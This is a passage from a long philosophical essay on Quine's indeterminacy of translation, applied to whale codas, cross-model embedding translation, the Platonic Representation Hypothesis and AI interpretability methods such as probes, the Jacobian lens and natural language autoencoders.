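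They began by imagining a mermaid fluent in both English and sperm whale. A translation counts as correct if it agrees with hers. Where English has no words for a whale's sonar, she might write "something about echolocation". They also assumed that her translation is among those the computer considers, and that the computer can estimate how plausible an English sentence is as a translation of something a whale might communicate. The computer then chooses the translator whose translations of the whole collection of recordings are most plausible. This is a version of the principle of charity in which a language model's probability estimates replace the interpreter's judgment of what is likely.

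In their first model language, every sentence states a relation between two things. Their example has three Welsh sentences, "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog", and four English ones, stating that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat mysids (small crustaceans). "Bwytaodd" occurs in every Welsh sentence, so it is probably "eat". The other three Welsh words could be matched to the four English animals in 24 ways. Only sharks eat their own kind, so "siarc" must be "shark", which makes "eog" "salmon" and "bennog" "herring".

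This example also shows why complexity helps, since each additional fact about who eats whom may rule out a wrong translation. Without "bwytaodd siarc siarc", we would know only that siarc eat eog and eog eat bennog. That fits sharks, salmon and herring, but it fits salmon, herring and mysids just as well.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a general result for large random networks of such facts. With 99 per cent probability, the share of sentences that the computer translates wrongly is at most a constant times

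log *n* / (*α*²*d*) + (1/*α*) × √(*r* log *n* / *m*)

The whales communicate about *r* of the *n* things that English sentences are about. Each thing has *d* connections on average, *m* is the number of recorded whale sentences, and *α* measures how far the two networks agree, from 0 for no relation between them to 1 for perfect agreement. Recording four times as many whale sentences halves the second term. The first term doesn't contain *m*, so more recordings don't reduce it. It falls only if the things have more connections or the two species agree about more of those connections. Halving *α* makes it four times as large.

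The second model language has no grammar at all. The only common ground is that some sentences are nonsense to everyone, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". A wrong translator will sometimes produce nonsense, and the computer can then reject it. The error is at most a constant times

log |*Θ*| / (*α* × min(*m*, |*T*|))

where |*Θ*| is the number of translators under consideration, |*T*| is the number of things the whales might communicate, and *α* is now the fraction of all sentences that are nonsense. The logarithm is roughly the length of the rules needed to specify a translator. Suppose those rules take up 1,000 binary digits, a tenth of all sentences are nonsense, and recordings are unlimited. If we ignore the constant, a language with 10,000 possible messages gives a limit of 1,000 / (0.1 × 10,000) = 1, which is no guarantee at all, since it allows every sentence to be wrong. A million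 possible messages bring the limit down to 1 per cent. Complexity helps here because the language outgrows the rules for translating it.

Experiments on small artificial languages were consistent with both results, which give Quine's critics a precise argument. Quine also required a translation manual to be a manageable set of rules, and in these models almost all the manageable manuals that fit a rich language translate almost every sentence the same way.

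But the results depend on randomness. Swapping two parts of a large random network almost always changes its structure, whereas a real language may have symmetrical regions. A manual that swapped "left" and "right" throughout would disturb few patterns, except those that reflect facts such as most people being right-handed. Quine's own example was of this sort, since Newton's laws are the same whether the solar system is at rest or drifting. Some ambiguity remains even in the second model, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some sets of translators no method could resolve it.

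The bilingual mermaid is a larger assumption, because it presupposes that there is a correct translation. Quine thought two bilinguals could speak both languages perfectly and still translate between them differently, and he would have expected the same of two mermaids. Goldwasser and colleagues come close to his worry when they describe a "philosophical quandary" in which two beings talk through a mistaken translator and both find the conversation natural. They count the translator as mistaken because the mermaid would disagree with it, but Quine would ask what makes her translation the correct one.

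### What the whales have shown so far

Whether the theorems apply to sperm whales depends on how complex their communication is. The whales exchange short bursts of clicks called codas. Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues at Project CETI (2024) analysed 8,719 codas and found 18 rhythms and 5 tempos, which whales combine with slight changes of timing and an occasional extra click. Whales in conversation imitate each other's changes of timing. In 2025 Gašper Beguš and colleagues reported that the clicks also differ in their mix of frequencies, much as the vowels "a" and "i" do.

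This makes the system much richer than a list of a couple of dozen fixed signals, but the theorems depend on how many distinct things the whales communicate and how those things are connected. The findings are about how many distinguishable sounds the whales make, and many sounds can serve one purpose, as when a bird uses a large repertoire of songs to attract a mate. Neither study identified what any coda means, and 8,719 codas is a small collection by the standards of machine translation.

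### Translating between models and between brains

Researchers have had more success translating between systems that resemble one another, such as text embedding models. These models turn a passage into a list of numbers, and two models usually produce lists that can't be compared directly. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built vec2vec, a program that converts one model's lists into another's without needing any passage that both models have processed. They trained it on one model's embeddings of a million passages and the other model's embeddings of a different million.

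The program passes each list through a shared intermediate space. During training, a second network learns to distinguish converted lists from genuine ones, so the converted cloud has to take on the shape of the target cloud. With only this constraint, a passage about sharks could end up where one about taxes belongs. The researchers therefore also required that a list converted there and back return to its starting point, and that passages similar before conversion stay similar afterwards. When they removed either requirement in one test, the program stopped finding the right match.

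They measured success partly by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The best average, 0.92, was for two models of the same basic design, whose lists were so alike that the researchers could match every passage correctly without conversion. The result for GTR and Granite, two models of different designs, is more impressive. Without conversion, their average similarity was slightly below zero and matching was no better than guessing. After conversion, the average was 0.81, and 99 per cent of the passages were closer to their correct counterpart than to any of the other 8,191 candidates.

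The program did worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. Converting from GTR to a model called E5, it found the right match 84 per cent of the time on passages like those it had trained on, 53 per cent on tweets, and 1 per cent on medical records. It also needed a lot of data. In another test, it was right 81 per cent of the time with 50,000 embeddings from one of the models, but only 1 per cent with 10,000. By comparison, the whole Arecibo message is shorter than many single paragraphs. Dar's rotations needed about 60,000 embeddings and worked at least as well as vec2vec, which suggests that the clouds of different text models are close to rotated copies of one another.

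Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, did much the same with people. Eight volunteers had each had their brain scanned while looking at up to 10,000 photographs, most of which the others never saw. The researchers turned each person's brain activity into embeddings using only that person's data. They used the photographs that the volunteers didn't share to find rotations between the eight sets of embeddings, then tested the rotations on 515 photographs that everyone had seen. Given one person's response to a photograph, they picked out another person's response to the same photograph 82 per cent of the time, whereas guessing would succeed about once in 500 attempts.

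The result is striking because nobody told the program which responses in two brains belonged together, but the conditions were about as favourable as possible. The volunteers were all human, they looked at photographs from the same collection, and the researchers used the same kind of program to make every person's embeddings, which may have added to the similarity. Even so, the distances didn't match exactly. The pattern of differences between images in one brain had an average correlation of 0.63 with the pattern in another.

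### Whether all models are converging

Jha and colleagues took their idea from Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola, who proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. The hypothesis is that networks trained for different purposes and on different kinds of data, including images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve. If that is true of networks in general, it might also be true of minds on other planets.

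Ramidi and Scharp set out the formal argument. Suppose the world is a sequence of events, each with its own photograph and its own sentence. If rain occurs in 20 per cent of events, umbrellas in 10 per cent, and both in 8 per cent, they occur together four times as often as they would by chance (0.08 compared with 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). That ratio will be the same in the photographs and the sentences. A common training method pushes the similarity between two embeddings towards the logarithm of this ratio, so with enough data an image network and a text network should produce the same cloud of points, apart from a rotation.

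A photograph can have many good captions, and a caption can fit many photographs, so the assumption that every event has one photograph and one sentence is false. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that image and text networks agree less when researchers allow for these multiple matches. In 2025 Megan Tjandrasuwita and colleagues had found that agreement depends on how much information the two kinds of data share.

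The measurements have caused more dispute than the argument. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images. For a given image, they compared the ten images that an image network placed nearest to it with the ten captions that a text network placed nearest to its caption, and checked how many of these images and captions belonged together. When Koepke and colleagues repeated this with larger collections, the overlap for one pair of networks fell from 13.5 per cent with 1,024 items to 0.8 per cent with 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest item to a photograph of a car may be the only other car, whichever network is used. In a large one, the nearest images will show cars photographed from the same angle, while the nearest captions will be about the same model of car.

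*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that a larger collection brings the ten nearest items closer, so the drop is at least partly an effect of scale. Koepke and colleagues would largely agree, because they were trying to measure finer distinctions. But agreement between two image networks, or two text networks, held up in the larger collections, so the drop doesn't occur with every pair of networks. Image and text networks both seem to group cars together, but they differ in which cars they place closest to a given car.

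In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways in which larger networks can look more alike than they are. Longer lists of numbers give higher scores on some measures even when two clouds are unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which will be higher by luck in deeper networks because there are more layers to choose from. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions many times and counting only agreement that exceeded what the shuffled data produced. The correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with image networks then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure of overall shape, but stayed near 0.85 on the measure of shared neighbours.

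They concluded that networks increasingly agree about which items are neighbours, though not about how far apart the items are, and presented this as a refinement of the hypothesis. Koepke and colleagues replied that the ten nearest items out of 1,024 are neighbours only in a loose sense, so the remaining agreement may only be about broad categories. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that the original trend appeared only on the measure of shared neighbours, and that Huh and colleagues themselves reported a "very weak trend" on another.

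Several later papers draw similar distinctions. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates agreement about relations from agreement about distances. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) finds that language models' representations match closely in overall layout but less closely in which sentences lie near each other. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) partly defends the hypothesis, reporting that better language models still match image networks more closely if the captions are clean and informative. It also finds that language models and image networks match each other much less closely than two networks of the same kind do.

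Agreement about broad categories would be enough for a translator who needs to know only that a message is about vehicles. A rotation that translates word for word also needs the distances to match, and the evidence that they match is good only when both clouds come from the same sort of data.

### The view from Earth

Ramidi and Scharp accept that embeddings from different sources share much of their structure, but deny that this structure reveals what reality is fundamentally like. "Dragon" is near "serpent" and "monster" in English, and the same is true of their Portuguese equivalents. The words for "dragon" match across the two languages even though there are no dragons. Other words, such as "hot", may describe how things seem to us. After one hand has been in warm water and the other in cold, the same lukewarm water feels cold to the first hand and hot to the second.

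They explain this using metasemantics, the theory of what makes a word or an internal state mean what it does. When things occur together in human experience, the corresponding words and shapes also occur together in the texts people write and the photographs they take. The embeddings match because they all derive from the experience of one species. Even photographs depend on us more than they appear to, since cameras record the wavelengths that human eyes can see, usually from the height of a human head.

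This explains dragons, which belong to human stories, better than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis does. It also explains why the methods do worst when two sets of texts record different parts of human life. Ramidi and Scharp leave open whether an alien's embeddings would match ours. On their account, that would depend on how far the same things occurred together in its experience as in ours. A creature that found its way by heat or echoes might share our patterns for planets and chemical elements but have quite different ones for food or danger.

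The Platonic explanation is hardly more encouraging for the receiver of a message. Its formal argument requires both parties to record the same events, and the sender has recorded events on another planet. The two clouds might overlap where both parties describe stars and atoms, but the receiver would have to find that overlap without knowing which part of the message described them.

Two AI systems that learned from human writing are in the same position as Ramidi and Scharp's English and Portuguese. Their embeddings can match very well because of this shared source, so the match is little evidence that a system with a different history would arrive at the same cloud of points.

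### Words matched with words

Even if the method worked perfectly and matched every word of an alien language with exactly one English word, it wouldn't show what any of the words refer to. The embeddings come from the texts, and a proxy function, which replaces the objects that words refer to with other objects, leaves every text unchanged. "Rabbit" occurs near "burrow" whether it refers to rabbits, rabbit stages, or everything in the universe except a rabbit. The distances between embeddings therefore stay the same, as does the rotation that aligns the two languages, so reference remains inscrutable.

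The method is a stronger objection to Quine's claim about whole sentences. People's speech and writing show which words occur together, so he couldn't dismiss these patterns as something hidden in their heads. A rival manual that translated many sentences differently would usually fail to preserve the distances between words, and a translator could reject it for that reason. Quine could answer that she has added a rule of her own. He required a manual to fit what speakers would accept and reject, and a manual might do that while pairing a common word with a rare and roundabout phrase. Preferring the manual that preserves distances would then be like preferring the simplest one, which he thought sensible but not evidence of any further fact about which translation is correct.

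Ramidi and Scharp think matching can also help with reference. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. They argue that it can't understand instructions for building a coconut catapult, because it has never come across a coconut. Ramidi and Scharp reply that an octopus with a camera could make embeddings of its own pictures, look for a transformation between those and the embeddings of the islanders' words, and use that transformation to generate a picture of a coconut.

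The results with larger collections suggest that the octopus would often get the right category and the wrong details. The proposal still improves on text alone, because it connects words with something the octopus has seen. The pictures could exclude the more extreme proxies, such as the whole universe apart from the rabbit, because a picture of a rabbit doesn't show that. But they wouldn't let the octopus tell rabbits from rabbit parts, just as pointing wouldn't let Quine's linguist do so.

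### Newman's objection

The British mathematician Max Newman had raised a more general difficulty in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we can know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts, and not what the parts or relations are. Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing about the world except how many things it contains.

Suppose someone tells us that some relation holds between the first and second of three things, between the second and third, and in no other case. This is true of a key, a candle and a spoon in a drawer, because we can define a relation that holds between the key and the candle, between the candle and the spoon, and nowhere else. We can do the same for any three things, so we have learned only that there are three of them.

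A cloud of 50,000 words is no different in principle. Give each word a different object, chosen at random, and define the "distance" between two objects as the distance between their words. The objects now have exactly the structure of the language. The only requirement is that there be 50,000 of them. Russell wrote to Newman and admitted that he was right. (Putnam's later argument, which led Lewis to natural properties, works in much the same way.)

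Newman's objection applies to the claim that words refer to whatever things in the world have the same structure as the cloud. To avoid it, someone who makes this claim has to specify which relation among things she means, and so rely on something besides structure. The objection doesn't affect the matching of one language with another, because we have already decided how to measure distance in both. We don't look for just any relation that would make the clouds agree, so they can easily fail to match.

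Lewis would require the relation to be natural. Ramidi and Scharp require things to occur together in people's experience and to cause the words to occur together in what people write. Either condition would exclude most of the random assignments. But rabbits, their undetached parts and their stages all occur with the same grass and foxes, so Ramidi and Scharp's condition can't distinguish them.

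## The reply that an AI system can be opened and examined

Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also rabbit parts and a stage of a rabbit's life, so no pattern in a text can show a translator which of these a word refers to. But a researcher who has an AI system's files can also record every number the system computes as it produces an answer, change any of them, and run the system again to see what happens. Quine's argument assumes that translators have only what people can observe of one another's behaviour, so perhaps his conclusion holds only for translators with that limit.

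Chalmers connects this idea with the difference between Davidson, whose interpreter starts from behaviour, and Lewis, who starts from all the physical facts about Karl, the person being interpreted. For AI systems, Chalmers adds a third starting point, the computational facts. For a neural network, these include its weights (the numbers that training sets), its activations (the numbers it computes for a particular input), and its history. Lewis admitted that interpreting Karl was not a real-life task because nobody could know that much about a person, but researchers can know nearly that much about an AI system.

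Quine would have expected little from examining the inside of an AI system. His two translators agree about everything in the foreign physicist's brain and still disagree about what the physicist believes. But Quine never showed that no fact about the brain could settle their disagreement, and researchers can look inside an AI system for a fact that would settle a similar one.

### A log of beliefs and goals

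Chalmers thinks researchers should look for propositional attitudes, attitudes such as belief or desire towards something that can be true or false. Finding out which concepts are active isn't enough. A system with an active concept of war might be representing that a war has started or that one hasn't. If it represents that a war has started, it might believe this, suppose it for the sake of argument, or have it as a goal.

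Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a long-term aim. A thought logger would use the computational facts about a system to list its attitudes as they change. In his example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. The log could never be complete, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, raining or Tuesday, and so on without end. Chalmers would therefore restrict it to the attitudes that are active or most important. He expects the work to take decades.

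### How a state gets its content

To write the log, a researcher needs a rule for working out what the numbers represent. Philosophers have proposed many such rules, and Chalmers finds two principles in most of them.

According to the information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the right conditions, perhaps those in which the creature evolved or the network was trained. Some neurons in the visual system respond to edges at a certain angle, so by this principle they represent such edges. According to the use principle, a state represents whatever it leads the system to deal with. If strengthening a state makes a system talk about cats or seek them out, that is evidence that the state represents cats.

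Few philosophers think either principle is enough. Information works well for perception but less well for addition or democracy, which no particular scene reliably brings to mind. Use works better for abstract concepts, but Chalmers remarks that theories based on it "often leave many indeterminacies". For example, one use principle holds that a system desires whatever its actions would bring about if its beliefs were true. In the case of Karl at the bus stop, this fits both the reading on which he wants the bus to stop and the one on which he wants it to drive past.

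Many theories now combine the two principles, but even together they don't distinguish rabbits from rabbit stages, since a system that detects or chases one also detects or chases the other.

Hilary Putnam gave a different reason to think that a system's internal states don't fully determine what its words refer to. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where a liquid looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Someone there could have the same internal states as a person on Earth but use "water" to refer to that other liquid. If Putnam is right, a researcher with a perfect record of a system's activations would also need to know what the system has been in contact with to determine what its words refer to. Chalmers suggests that she could add those facts where she has them and otherwise use a description such as "the clear liquid around here", which depends less on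 the system's surroundings.

### A game board and a tower

A probe is a small program that predicts some fact from a network's activations. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the moves of Othello, a board game in which players place black and white tiles and turn over each other's. They then trained probes to predict which tiles were on which squares, such as whether there was a black tile on e4. The probes succeeded, so the activations contain information about the board.

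Probing relies on the information principle, and correlations are easy to find, so a probe may extract information that the network never uses. To test whether the network used it, the researchers altered the activations so that the probe would classify e4 as holding a white tile. The network's next moves changed to suit a board with a white tile there. This counts against a rival account, also consistent with good play, on which the network has only learned which moves tend to follow which and keeps no record of the board.

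Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg (2023) then found that a simpler kind of probe worked much better when they used it to tell whether a tile belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. The same state could therefore be translated as either "black tile on e4" or "my tile on e4", and anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other. The second translation is simpler, but a researcher who was certain that Othello is about black and white might not have thought of it.

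Other researchers begin by intervening in the model. Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) gave a language model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They scrambled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer gave this answer, then restored them a few at a time to see which ones brought it back. Some activations in a middle layer mattered especially. After the researchers changed the weights there, the model completed the sentence with "Rome" and also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower.

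Chalmers points out that this method relies almost entirely on use. The altered model behaved in some ways like someone who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The use principle gives no exact rule for how much of this behavior is enough, so it can leave open whether the model has the belief.

### 45,543 readings of a tiny network

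A language model has too many parts for anyone to check every rival account of how it works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, therefore studied networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. They asked whether explanations of a network are identifiable, meaning that only one passes the usual tests.

Their first network computes "exclusive-or". It takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It has two layers of three neurons between the inputs and the output. A programmer could build exclusive-or from simpler steps in several ways. One is to work out "A or B" and "A and B", and give 1 if the first is true and the second false. Another is to work out "A but not B" and "B but not A", and give 1 if either is true. Both methods always give the same answers, so only the intermediate steps could show which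 one a network uses.

The researchers first looked for the part of the network that computes the answer. They tested each possible subnetwork, a selection of neurons and connections leading from the inputs to the output, by removing everything else. Eighty-five subnetworks still gave the right answer every time.

They then tried to read each neuron in these subnetworks as a logical step. A made-up neuron shows why this can have more than one result. Suppose its activation is simply the sum of the inputs. To read it as a logical step, we have to decide which activations count as 0 and which as 1:

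| A, B | Activation | If 1 and above count as 1 | If only 2 counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Reading | | "A or B" | "A and B" |

Neurons in the next layer must make sense as logical steps that start from these results, which rules out many combinations. Each subnetwork still had an average of 535.8 complete readings, for a total of 45,543.

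The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for exclusive-or and searching the network for groups of neurons that might hold their intermediate results. To test a group, they replaced its activations with those from a different input and checked whether the output changed as it should if the network used that algorithm. They found 159 mappings between an algorithm and the network that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

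In these totals, two explanations count as different even if they only place the same algorithm in different neurons, and two subnetworks may differ by a single connection. So the network does not have 45,543 different methods of computing exclusive-or. But the search excluded all readings in which several neurons together carry out one step, so there are more readings than it found.

Larger networks had far more explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with between two and five neurons in each of the two middle layers, and report these medians for the networks in which they found any explanation at all:

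| | Two neurons per layer | Five neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of subnetworks | 38 | 910,000 |
| Mappings from algorithms | 8 | 3,700 |

The first row is an underestimate because the researchers had to skip the largest subnetworks. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping.

The researchers trained networks with three neurons per layer to compute up to six logical functions at once. They found fewer explanations with each added function up to four, and no clear change after that. They had expected a fall because a network with several tasks has less spare capacity. Language models have many tasks but also many neurons, and nobody knows which matters more.

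The problem also appeared in a somewhat larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 subnetworks that could perform the task. Méloux and colleagues warn that all these results come from toy networks, which differ drastically from large language models. The problem may not arise in the larger systems, but they think anyone who expects it to disappear should show why.

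The researchers could read and change every number in these networks, so the surplus of explanations wasn't due to missing data. But their tests used only some of that data. They suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. The neuron in the example above can also be described accurately as adding up its inputs. It has two readings only because we translated it into "and" and "or". Much of the surplus may come from the translator's choice of vocabulary, and a better choice could reduce it.

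### Random networks and dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. They wanted to show that testing thousands of spots without correcting for chance can produce false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI research. Probes, and even some methods based on interventions, have produced plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights.

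One of its experiments used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Probes trained on any layer of the trained model could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much more accurately than chance. The researchers then trained probes on 100 copies of the model with random weights. The probes on the trained model did not do significantly better than those on the random copies at any layer. When the task was to identify parts of speech, they did significantly better only at the middle layers.

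A random network can pass such a test because much of the information about the words survives the scrambling, and the probe learns to recover it. Under the information principle, correlation is sufficient for representation, so a network with random weights would represent whether a review was favourable. Someone who finds that absurd can also require that the correlation result from training, but that requirement relies on a theory about what gives a state its content, and she can't determine from the activations whether that theory is right.

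The paper's first remedy is to use random networks as a standard of comparison. Suppose a researcher tests *B* random networks and *b* of them score at least as well as the trained one. The probability of such a result by luck is then estimated as

*p* = (1 + *b*) / (*B* + 1)

When none of 20 random networks does as well, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the customary limit of 0.05. The paper also recommends that researchers state what they are trying to explain, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure success. They should report how much the best explanation gets wrong, how far it depends on the data they happened to use, and any other explanations that fit equally well.

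Comparing a trained network with random ones can't help a researcher choose between explanations that all fit the trained network. She needs better interventions for that, as a small example in the paper shows. A signal *X* is 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. If we disable B, the output still equals *X*, so A alone seems to produce it. If we disable A instead, B alone seems to produce it. We can't use simplicity to choose between these explanations, because A and B are exactly alike, and simplicity counts against the correct explanation, which mentions both neurons. But if we force A to 1 when *X* is 0, the output becomes 1, which refutes the explanation that B alone produces it. Forcing B to 1 instead refutes the explanation that A alone does.

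Nobody could have found this out from the output alone, so it is a clear success for inside access. In a large network, the right interventions are hard to find because backup routes may operate only in certain circumstances.

The paper says that a person who believes in one true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out. Quine would go further and ask whether one true algorithm exists. In the two-neuron example it does, if we agree to describe the system in terms of A and B.

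### Putting internal states into words

A probe detects only what a researcher trained it to detect. Newer methods are meant to produce a description without the researcher choosing in advance what to look for. Gurnee and colleagues introduced one such method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), and applied it mainly to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

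The lens measures which words a state inclines the model to produce, now or later in the text. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a tiny change in the state would affect the model's final layer, and averaged the result over a thousand texts. This gives a table of numbers, *J*. If *h* is the state and *W* is the model's own table for turning its final layer into scores for words, then, leaving out a step that adjusts the scale, the score of each word is given by

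*W* × *J* × *h*

The reading consists of the words with the highest scores. When the researchers asked the model to think of a sport, "Soccer" scored highly just before the model answered "Soccer".

They checked such readings by changing the model's internal state. When they replaced the "Soccer" part of the state with an equal amount of "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across many categories, the substituted item was among the model's five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials. They also took fuller representations of concepts and split each into the part that the lens could express and the rest. Swapping the part that the lens could express worked in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the rest, though the rest made up about 93 per cent of the representation by a standard measure of variation.

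The sport experiment is a weak check because the researchers built the lens from effects on the model's words, so they should expect it to predict and control those words. In a better check, they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", neither of which was related to the sentence. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the method on an open model, so the method doesn't depend on access to Claude.

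Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens covers only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one. They also acknowledge that a state has no unique breakdown into words, because the vocabulary has more items than the state has dimensions. They prefer a breakdown that uses few words, generally no more than 25. This is a sensible maxim for a translator, much like Quine's advice to take a short word as the name of a whole animal.

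The lens translates a state into the model's own words. If it gives "rabbit", we learn that the state makes the model more likely to produce the word "rabbit", but we can still ask what that word refers to.

### A round trip through English

Other methods produce whole sentences. A natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, consists of two altered copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, turns an internal state *h* into a short English description. The second, the reconstructor, estimates the state from that description alone. Training minimises the squared difference between the original state and the estimate, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, report that for three Claude models the estimates captured about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the original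 states.

A successful round trip doesn't show that the description is true. If the verbaliser swapped "rabbit" and "mouse" in all its descriptions, and the reconstructor learned the same code, the recovered states would be just as accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guard against private codes by first training the verbaliser on ordinary summaries of the text and then penalising it for drifting from that style. These measures keep the descriptions readable, but as Šekrst and Geld argue, a description can pick out a state without explaining what it does.

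An intervention can rule out the swapped code. While a Claude model was writing a couplet, the verbaliser's description indicated that the model intended to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse", used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into states, and added the difference to the model's own state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Under the swapped code, a researcher would have had to type "rabbit" to get "mouse". In a similar experiment, the researchers edited a description to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and the model's answers changed too. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state in the second experiment influences the model's choice, but point out that it might be a belief, a representation of the instructions, or just a tendency towards a particular output.

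They prefer tests that don't depend on the description. In one test they discuss, a Claude model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas and replaced it with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". But the researchers had identified the features using a simplified copy of the model, so a flaw in the copy could have misled them.

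Recent measurements suggest that the descriptions usually get the subject right but are unreliable about details. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a scoring model picked the true description of a state over descriptions of other states in all 320 comparisons. When the rival was a fluent description with one to four claims changed, it picked the true one only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that training for the round trip made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. A different training signal kept the benefit and slowed the growth of such details. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Bazzani and Mossing extended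 the method in ways that reduced the number of false claims. They also tested the descriptions on tasks such as revealing whether a hint had misled the model. Results on every task improved early in training, but further training could make some worse.

Another problem is that verbalisers often seem to reconstruct the original text and then generate a plausible explanation from it, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). Such a description could be true without being evidence of what the system does with the state.

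### What the numbers leave open

The rabbit and mouse experiment rules out a swap made only in the descriptions, but it can't rule out a proxy function that also reinterprets the poem, so that "rabbit" stands for mice and "mouse" for rabbits wherever they occur. This reinterpretation leaves all activations and intervention results unchanged, so no experiment on a system's internals could count against it.

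To exclude it, a researcher needs something like the information principle. If photographs of rabbits activate the "rabbit" state and photographs of mice don't, she has a reason to say the state is about rabbits. If the system has only processed text, she would have to trace the connection through the people who had seen the animals and wrote the text. Chalmers thinks language models may inherit the meanings of the words they use in roughly this way, though he says it is tricky to determine how far their attitudes are about the world and how far they are about words.

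Sentences present a similar difficulty. Suppose a system has learned Newton's physics, and a researcher finds a state that records how fast the solar system is moving through absolute space. Its value is zero, but a rival translator could interpret that zero as a steady drift and adjust every other velocity to match. Examining the system doesn't settle which translation is right, because the two differ only in which velocity they count as zero. Researchers haven't yet had a pair of translations to test that differ more seriously. If one exists, access to the system's internals may well decide between them, for example by showing that the system contains nothing corresponding to a distinction that one translation requires.

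Quine could reply that the principles about information and use are themselves further analytical hypotheses. A defender of Chalmers could answer, as Chomsky would, that a theory of content which correctly predicted the effects of interventions on many different systems would deserve as much belief as any other good scientific theory. Chomsky never said which facts would make a translation correct, but researchers can now name and measure some of them, such as what a system's internal state correlates with and what happens when they change it.

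## The view that some AI meanings may have no human equivalent

Most people who use an AI system read its English without looking at its internal states, and they assume that "rabbit" means what it means when they say it. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether this assumption is justified, and some think a machine could mean things that no human sentence expresses.

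### Luke and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two occurrences of the same sentence. Luke, a logic student, texts a friend that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. At a picnic, ants crawling through the sand happen to trace the same words. The sentence is false because Kurt Gödel proved this. But only Luke has made a mistake about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because the ants haven't said anything about anyone.

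Luke's knowledge of Peano can't explain the difference, because he has almost none. He has read one sentence about Peano, which was false, and the belief he took from it is true of Gödel instead. His word refers to Peano because he got it from a writer who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano himself. Hilary Putnam similarly argued that a person who can't tell elms from beeches still refers to elms when she says "elm", because she relies on people who can tell them apart.

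Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model trained only on text may use the word "apple" to refer to apples, unlike the ants' marks. The model has never seen an apple, but Luke has never met Peano either. The sentences the model learned from have histories that connect them with apples, and this may be enough even if the model has no access to those histories. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine a man called Izzy who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and learned English through a screen. If Izzy wrote that Peano proved the theorem, most of us would say that he was wrong about Peano.

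For Mandelkern and Linzen, the important question is whether a model belongs to the community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. Luke belongs to it partly because he intends, without having to think about it, to use the name as others do. Ants have no such intention. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models do, and they don't claim to have shown that models' words refer.

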